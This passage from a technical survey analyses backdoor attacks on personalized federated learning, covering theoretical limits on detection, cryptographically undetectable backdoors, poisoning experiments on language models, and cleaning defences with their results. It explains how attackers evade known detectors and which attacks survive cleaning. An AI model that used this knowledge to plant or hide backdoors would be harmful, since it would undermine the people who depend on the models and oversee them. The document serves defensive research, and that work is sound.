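| Above 4 | 10% | 15% |

If the client flags every model with an index above 2, it catches 40% of attacked models and wrongly flags 30% of clean ones. If it flags only those above 4, the rates are 15% and 10%. No rule based on this index can make the gap between these two rates larger than ten percentage points.

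The same reasoning applies to everything a client can observe, including all the weights. Let $P$ be the distribution of these observations without an attack and $Q$ their distribution with one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of observations $A$:

$$d=\max_A|Q(A)-P(A)|.$$

A test amounts to choosing the set $A$ that raises an alarm. Its detection rate is $Q(A)$ and its false positive rate is $P(A)$, so

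$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le d.$$

If $d=0.1$ and the client accepts a 5% false positive rate, it can detect at most 15% of attacks. The lowest possible value of $R$, the chance of error that Pichler and colleagues use, is $(1-d)/2$, or 45%. A better test can approach these limits but not beat them, because no calculation on the same observations can increase $d$.

Nobody can calculate $d$ for a real federation, but a successful test shows that it is large. For example, ARGUS had an 82.8% detection rate and a 2.4% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, so $d$ was about 0.8 or more for that attack and evidence. A failed test does not show that $d$ is small, since another test might do better.

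Pichler and colleagues also give an upper bound on $d$. If an attacker poisons each of $N$ training examples with probability $\gamma$, then $d$ is at most $\gamma N$ times the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples. For an attacker who poisons about 250 images, the bound guarantees some concealment only if that distance is below 1/250. The distribution of images with a corner patch hardly overlaps with that of ordinary images, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound guarantees no concealment.

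### No single test for every attack

Pichler and colleagues prove that no universal detector, meaning one that works without any assumptions about the attack, can exist when the number of possible training examples is infinite. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples, which makes its task easier than Client 3's. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to random guessing.

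The number of possible digital images is finite but enormous. If the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by as little as 0.1%, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% on CIFAR-10 would take at least $10^{3697}$ training images. Collecting more clean images for comparison does not lower this number.

A two-dimensional example shows how an attacker can exploit a known test. The detector projects each training example onto one fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected distribution. Pichler and colleagues replaced about half of 150 examples with shifted copies that had the opposite label, choosing the shift so that the projections kept their distribution. This moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). By their formula, the poisoned examples lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in the perpendicular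 direction, so a detector that projected onto that direction would have caught them easily.

The theorem does not rule out a test that works against a stated kind of attack, such as fixed patches below a certain size. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to rely on an assumption about the kind of attack to perform well.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

The total-variation bound holds even for a client with unlimited computing power. A real client has limited computing power, and clean and backdoored models may differ in ways that would take it impossibly long to find.

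Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can slightly alter any application and reverse the classifier's decision. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish such classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than chance. Here "efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. They prove three main results:

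| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to its queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in noise is hard |

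Client 3 can read its model's weights, so the first result does not rule out that it could notice a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the network. But they also prove that no efficient procedure, even one given the weights, can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Searching for a trigger would therefore fail on such a model, however many clean images the client had.

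In the other two results, the client cannot detect the backdoor from the weights, but the networks are much simpler. The company can run the usual training algorithm on the usual data and tamper only with the random numbers. These backdoors are weak in one respect. The company adds the same secret change to every input it alters, so anyone who sees an altered input beside its original can work out the change and use it.

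*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a limit on detection that holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power. In the networks it studies, a fixed random first layer compresses $n$ input values into $m$. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing the input a hundredfold would make this bound about 0.1, the same value as in the invented example.

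Their theorem also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Unlike the backdoors in this literature, theirs lets its owner change any input substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same. Client 3's attacker instead wants a small change to produce the answer "frog". Bogdanov and colleagues cite another 2026 result that covers pretrained image classifiers, but it hides the backdoor only from efficient tests.

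### Why these theorems do not settle the federated case

These theorems assume that one party controls the training of the whole model, or at least its random starting weights, whereas a malicious client controls only its own updates. The full-access results depend on a first layer with a carefully chosen distribution, and honest training would change that layer. The result for any classifier adds a mechanism to the network, but a malicious client has to work within the architecture the server sets. Even if a malicious client replaced the global model for one round, honest clients would start changing the weights again in the next.

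Client 3 then retrains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can survive retraining. Any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes. A client in a federation would notice that training had no effect on its model. They leave open whether backdoors hidden even from someone with full access to the model can also survive retraining.

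The later paper *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use the labels of training examples alone to plant a rule that is cryptographically hard to recover. For such a backdoor to work, training must have learned the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

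Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker and the defender both learned the rule as they received more examples. When it depended on a cryptographically hard problem, neither did better than chance.

The theorem is of limited help to Client 3 because it concerns recovering a trigger rule from labelled examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Client 3 has no triggered examples before the attack. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly, which malicious clients can do. None of these theorems shows that a federated attacker can always hide a backdoor, or that a client can always find one.

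### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Even unlimited computing power would therefore not help a client that has no clear definition of a backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the label "cat", which was still correct because a cat can wear a hat. Models trained on these data became more likely to label other images "cat" when someone added a hat. An attacker may not need to change the data at all, because adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to label them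 "deer".

If Client 3 reconstructed a small antler-like pattern for "deer", it could not tell from the pattern whether an attacker had planted it or the model had learned it from real deer. Either way, someone could use the pattern to fool the model. An alarm would be correct if it meant that the model had this weakness, but might be false if it meant that someone had attacked the model.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences and the ways in which each can fail:

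| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Triggered and clean examples separate in the model's hidden features | An attacker that knows the defence makes them overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | An attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | An attacker uses poisoned examples with correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Real tasks often depend on rare features |

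Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with that feature after training on $k$ others that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, labelled those images with a single class and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They justify the assumption by arguing that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no basis for a defence to single out the planted feature.

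Their detection method uses an approximation that takes less compute, and it has a guarantee when the assumption holds. But it looks for poisoned training examples, which Client 3 does not have. It would also have difficulty detecting triggers built from the target class's own features, because the examples with the strongest "frog" features might be genuine photographs of frogs.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

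Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define the problem as a game in which the defender examines a particular input, as STRIP does. They chose this version because of the result by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable from the model alone. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no classifier $f$ from a known class $\mathcal F$.
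2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including those that know the strategy. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

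$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $\mathcal F$ can label in every possible combination. Defence is therefore reliable only if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of ordinary inputs than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

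In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspect model on $m-1$ random inputs, learns from the outputs to predict the model's output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote. If none of the random inputs activates the backdoor, the prediction should match the original classifier's output, so a disagreement suggests that the suspicious input contains a trigger.

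This guarantee needs far more data than Client 3 has. The strategy's false positive rate is at most $2\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)/m$, where $m$ is the number of images used in each vote, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 10% takes $m=20\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$. For a VC dimension of one million, which is plausible for a large neural network, each vote would use 20 million images. The images don't need labels, but Client 3 has only 500 of them.

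Limits on computing power change which classes a defender can protect. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence but can't be learned efficiently. For small decision trees with all inputs equally likely, a defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for polynomial-size circuits, which include almost any practical computation, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions.

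The positive results also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Attackers in personalized federated learning choose their triggers, and PFedBA and Bad-PFL fit them closely to the model. This theorem therefore gives Client 3 no guarantee.

### Planted behaviour or ordinary vulnerability

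Bad-PFL's triggers imitate features of the target class, which honest clients teach the model anyway. If the malicious clients trained honestly and used their copies of the global model only to compute triggers, federations with and without these clients would produce the same distribution of models. Then $d$ would be 0, and any test of the model would have a detection rate equal to its false positive rate. Client 3's model might still label an altered truck "frog", but the altered image would be an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness that nobody planted.

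How closely Bad-PFL resembles this case depends on how much its malicious updates add. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that part of their trigger, the noise that obscures an image's true class, is technically similar to a standard adversarial attack. But they say that adversarial attacks look for existing weaknesses when a model is in use, whereas Bad-PFL acts during training and is meant to create a backdoor. They also argue that malicious clients strengthen the global model's reliance on the target class's features, and that personalized models pick up this reliance because they are similar to the global model.

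This is plausible, but the training step they cite for it adjusts only the network that generates triggers and leaves the classifier unchanged. Any strengthening has to come from the next step, in which the malicious client trains the classifier on triggered images and sends the result to the server.

Fan and colleagues do not report Bad-PFL's success rate in a federation without malicious training. They vary the number of malicious clients from 1 to 20 and the weight on triggered images from 0.1 to 0.5, but they don't test zero for either. With one malicious client among 100, Bad-PFL could still succeed 94.0% of the time, while the two older attacks in the comparison had low success rates. This is consistent with the models having most of the weakness before any malicious training, although one malicious client might also be enough to plant it.

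Their other experiments do not settle the question. Removing the target-class features from the trigger cut its success rate to 13.7% under FedBN and 12.8% under FedRep. Removing only the noise that obscures the true class left the rate at 68.6% and 79.3%, respectively. These results show which part of the trigger matters most, but not how the model came to respond to it. Fan and colleagues ran a control without an attack, but only for two older attacks whose artificial triggers a clean model would not be expected to associate with the target class.

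A suitable control would be to run the same federation twice. In one run, the malicious clients would send poisoned updates as usual. In the other, they would train their classifiers only on clean images but still fit a new trigger generator to the global model. A generator reused from the poisoned run might work less well on the clean model and make it look safer than it is.

If the attack succeeded 98% of the time in the poisoned run and 95% in the clean one, malicious training would have added little, and most of the danger would come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability. If the clean rate were 15%, malicious training would have caused nearly all of the danger. If it were 60%, malicious training would have strengthened an existing weakness.

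The control would also guard against measurement errors. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks, reports that bugs in public code for adding triggers and evaluating backdoors substantially inflate attack success. A bug that also inflated attack success in the clean run would show up as an implausibly high rate there.

Another check would be whether the attacker can do anything that others can't. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples partly because using the backdoors requires a secret key. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this advantage by comparing what the backdoor's owner can do to the best an efficient outsider can do. By this measure, one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid even from someone with full access to the model gives its owner less power than an outsider already has.

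For Bad-PFL, an honest client could train its own trigger generator on the global model. If its triggers fooled other clients' models as often as the attacker's did, the attacker would have no advantage over an honest client. Fan and colleagues do not report this comparison. Without it or the clean run, Bad-PFL's near-normal anomaly index of 2.2 could mean either that the attack hides its backdoor well or that it plants very little.

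A test could still be useful despite equal vulnerability, because malicious training might leave traces in the weights even if it barely changed how often the triggers worked. Client 3 could use a test for those traces to detect that an attacker had taken part, but a model that passed the test could be just as easy to fool.

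## Cleaning the model without first detecting a backdoor

Removing a backdoor does not require detecting it first, so Client 3 can clean its model whether or not it was attacked. Missed detections and false alarms then no longer matter. But cleaning may reduce the model's accuracy even if it had no backdoor, and may fail to remove one that exists.

### Four cleaning methods

The simplest method is for the client to keep fine-tuning the whole model on its own clean photographs. The experiments on forgetting showed that this weakens some backdoors and leaves others intact.

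Simple-Tuning, the removal method of Qin and colleagues, replaces the classification head. The client freezes the feature extractor, sets the head's weights to random values and trains only the head, for ten passes over its data. Qin and colleagues compared this with retraining the existing head without the reset. These are the attack success rates for models trained by plain averaging on CIFAR-10:

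| Network and trigger | No cleaning | Head retrained, no reset | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corner patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, blended picture | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, corner patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, blended picture | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

A simplified calculation suggests why the reset matters. Suppose that the head multiplies an image's features $\phi(x)$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each class, and that the trigger adds a vector $v$ to the features. The trigger then adds $Wv$ to the scores. One training step on a clean photograph, with predicted probabilities $p$, true label $y$ and step size $\eta$, changes $Wv$ by

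$$-\eta\,(p-y)\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot v\big).$$

If clean photographs have no component along $v$, this change is zero, and training does not alter the link between the trigger and "frog". Resetting the head erases the link, but on ResNet-18 the attacks still succeeded 39% to 47% of the time, perhaps because the features of triggered images partly resemble those of the target class, so a new head relearns some of the link.

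Neural attention distillation (NAD), from *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), uses two copies of the suspect model. The client fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data. It then trains the other, the student, to classify the same data correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. With $a_l$ and $a_l^*$ the student's and teacher's maps at layer $l$, the student minimises

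$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\sum_l\left\|\frac{a_l(x)}{\|a_l(x)\|}-\frac{a_l^*(x)}{\|a_l^*(x)\|}\right\| ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight on matching. The 2021 paper found this far more effective than standard fine-tuning or pruning. However, the teacher starts as a copy of the suspect model, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning can survive in the teacher too. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that NAD still left a significant attack success rate and lowered accuracy. Their own version also matches the relationships between maps from different layers.

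I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), alternates between attack and repair. It looks for the small change $\delta$ that does most damage when added to every clean image, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it classifies the altered images correctly:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

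The "implicit hypergradient" in the title is a way of adjusting the parameters that accounts for how the worst $\delta$ will change in response. The method does not need to know the target class or the trigger's shape. The paper reports that it was the only defence tested that worked against all eleven attacks, and that it remained effective with 100 clean samples. But the method looks for one change that works on every image, whereas Bad-PFL computes a new one for each.

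### Results on personalized models

Fan and colleagues applied all four methods to models trained with FedRep on CIFAR-10:

| Cleaning method | Neurotoxin success | Bad-PFL success | Clean accuracy, Bad-PFL models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 98.0% | 80.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 45 steps | 16.2% | 97.0% | 81.1% |
| Simple-Tuning | 19.8% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| NAD | 25.9% | 86.3% | 76.3% |
| I-BAU | 12.4% | 76.6% | 79.6% |

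I-BAU reduced Neurotoxin's success rate to nearly the 10% expected from chance, but Bad-PFL still worked on three images in four. Retraining on real photographs reinforces the features that Bad-PFL uses. Fan and colleagues can think of only one countermeasure, which is to fine-tune without any images of the target class, and this would badly damage accuracy on that class. Client 3 does not know the target class, so it could not choose which images to leave out.

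The PFedBA attack succeeded 42.4% of the time after Simple-Tuning. Fan and colleagues don't report its success rate without a defence, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The reduction may be small, because under FedRep every honest client already trains its own head on clean data, and Simple-Tuning mostly repeats that step. Simple-Tuning can help more under full sharing, where the head comes from the server.

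Under FedBN, the specialised methods did worse than plain fine-tuning against Neurotoxin. The attack's success rate fell from 59.5% to 18.4% after 45 steps of fine-tuning, but only to 52.4% after NAD and 50.5% after I-BAU. Against Bad-PFL, no method brought the rate below 75%.

Lyu and colleagues tested NAD on Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT, a network-traffic dataset, but not on CIFAR-10. With NAD applied, PFedBA's success rate across ten personalization methods ranged from 72.5% to 92.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 71.4% to 98.6% on N-BaIoT. They attribute this to the backdoored model's resemblance to a clean one, but NAD also did little against some older attacks. For clients that fine-tune the global model on Fashion-MNIST, it cut PFedBA's success rate by 8.7 points, Neurotoxin's by 8.2 and CerP's by 7.3, which suggests that NAD was simply weak in this setting.

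In a few cases, attack success was higher after NAD. Under FedRep on Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 17.8% without a defence to 35.6% with NAD for PGD, and from 29.1% to 39.7% for plain poisoning. Lyu and colleagues do not explain these increases. Cleaning may have partly reactivated a dormant backdoor, but either way, a client cannot assume that cleaning is harmless.

### The cost in accuracy

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, NAD lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 to 5.2 points and I-BAU lowered it by 0.7 to 2.9 points across three attacks and two personalization methods. Fine-tuning for 45 steps raised clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Lyu and colleagues also ran NAD on unattacked models. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 4.6 points under FedBN and pFedMe but rose by 0.5 points under Ditto, so NAD's effect on accuracy depends heavily on how the client personalizes.

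A rough calculation shows when the cost is worth paying. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the model has a backdoor, $q$ the share of inputs that carry the trigger if it does, and $H$ the harm of one successful attack, measured in ordinary errors. If cleaning lowers accuracy by $c$ and attack success by $\Delta$, it is worthwhile when

$$\pi\,q\,H\,\Delta>c .$$

Suppose that 5% of models have a backdoor and that attackers put the trigger in 1% of the inputs to those models. Against Bad-PFL under FedRep, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate by 21.4 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 points. If clean models lose as much accuracy, I-BAU is worthwhile when one successful attack does at least as much harm as about 66 ordinary errors. For NAD, the threshold is about 680 errors. A hospital might reasonably use I-BAU, but a client that sorts holiday photographs would probably use neither.

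A cleaning method may make a model worse at recognizing the target class without lowering its measured accuracy. Simple-Tuning raised accuracy on ResNet-18 by about three points, but Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on each client's own test data. If Client 3 trained a new head on its 500 photographs, only two of which show frogs, the model might rarely predict "frog" afterward. Frogs are 0.4% of the client's data, so its measured accuracy would barely change. The attack would also fail more often, because it succeeds only when the model predicts "frog". Some of Simple-Tuning's apparent success may therefore come from clients whose new heads rarely predict the target class. Reporting accuracy on that class alongside attack success would show how much.

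### Cleaning during training

Other defences clean the model throughout training. In *BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each client trains a shared model, which it sends to the server, and a personal model, which it keeps. Each learns from the client's labels and from the other's predictions, a process called mutual distillation. The client also aligns the two models' heatmaps, which show the image regions that most influenced the predicted class. Because Zhu and colleagues expect backdoors to travel mainly through deeper layers, they give layer $l$ the weight

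$$\beta_l=\frac{1}{1+\gamma l}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, the first layer has a weight of one half and the ninth a weight of one tenth. The paper's text applies these weights when the personal model learns from the shared one, but its printed loss function applies them in the other direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested BDPFL with three attackers among the ten clients in every round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

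| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, BDPFL | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 57.0% | 1.9% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| DBA (splits the trigger among attackers) | 81.6% | 2.5% | 72.9% | 80.7% |
| BapFL | 63.9% | 1.3% | 76.5% | 80.3% |
| PFedBA | 100% | 6.2% | 85.8% | 86.1% |

This is the best result against PFedBA of any defence discussed here, and it did not reduce accuracy. Without the heatmaps, DBA succeeded 14.7% of the time and accuracy fell to 71.1%. Zhu and colleagues did not test BDPFL against Bad-PFL, and its success against PFedBA may not carry over, because the personal model still learns from real photographs of the target class. All honest clients in the experiments ran BDPFL, so the results do not show how well it would protect Client 3 if no other client used it.

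*PFL-ALP* (2025) combines cleaning with filtering. The server groups clients' models to limit the effect of uneven data, and each client then purifies the model it receives with a form of NAD that also uses its personalized model. Using the personalized model could help with NAD's main weakness, which is that its teacher is made from the suspect model. With 30% to 90% of clients malicious, the method cut attack success by more than 69.4 points and lowered accuracy by less than 12.4 points. An attack that had always worked could still succeed up to 30.6% of the time, and a 12-point loss would be hard to accept for a client that might not be under attack. The abstract mentions only "various backdoor attacks", so these figures are not evidence that the method stops PFedBA or Bad-PFL.

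Clients can also train against artificial triggers. In *FedBAP* (Yan et al., 2025), each client reconstructs a trigger's mask, much as Neural Cleanse does, and the server averages the masks. Each client then designs a pattern that fits the averaged mask and disturbs the model's features as much as possible. It pastes this pattern onto its own images and trains on them with their correct labels. The server strengthens this training when its effect starts to fade.

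On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FedBAP reduced average attack success from 97.9% to 1.6% for BadNets, from 100% to 2.4% for A3FL, and from 91.3% to 2.3% for LP, which poisons selected layers. Accuracy rose by three to four points in each case. When the server did not adjust the training strength, BadNets still succeeded 97.3% of the time, so Client 3 could not expect the same protection from running only the client's part. Yan and colleagues tested only ordinary federated learning and left personalized learning to future work. They did not test PFedBA or Bad-PFL, and a method built around one shared mask seems poorly suited to noise that covers the whole image and changes each time.

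### Comparing answers before and after cleaning

Cleaning also gives the client a way to test new images if it keeps the old model. The client runs both versions on each image and flags the image if their answers differ. This exposes a triggered image only if the cleaned model no longer responds to the trigger, just as comparing the received and personalized models works only if the personalized one no longer responds. The cleaned model is a more accurate reference than one that Client 3 trained alone, and the client can estimate the false positive rate by counting how often the two versions disagree on its held-out photographs.

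Published success rates limit how well this would work. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of triggered images before cleaning and $s'$ afterwards, cleaning changes the model's answer on a share between $s-s'$ and $2-s-s'$. For the corner patch on ResNet-18 with Simple-Tuning, that share is 50% to 72%. For Bad-PFL under FedRep, it is 21% to 25% with I-BAU and 1% to 5% with 45 steps of fine-tuning. The test therefore misses most of the images on which cleaning has failed.

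Until the attacker uses the backdoor, a client learns little by comparing the model's answers before and after cleaning. On clean photographs, the comparison shows only how much cleaning changed the model's ordinary answers, and cleaning also changes those in a model without a backdoor. When NAD lowers accuracy by four points, at least 4% of answers must change, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

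### Checking whether cleaning worked

Researchers measure backdoor removal by the drop in attack success rate. Client 3 cannot measure this drop because it knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

A client cannot use clean accuracy to judge whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, because accuracy can rise slightly whether or not the attack is weakened. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned models for 45 steps, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for Neurotoxin under FedBN, and attack success fell by 41 points. For Bad-PFL under FedRep, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but attack success fell by only one point.

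The client could reconstruct a trigger and check that it no longer works after cleaning, but the real trigger may still work, as it did after Wang and colleagues switched off neurons in their face-recognition model.

The client could also plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, clean the copy and measure what remains. This test would show whether a cleaning method fails completely on the client's data, but it could also give false confidence, since the result applies only to similar attacks. If Client 3 had tested with something like Neurotoxin under FedRep, I-BAU would have appeared to work, reducing attack success to 12.4%. Against Bad-PFL, I-BAU left attack success at 76.6%.
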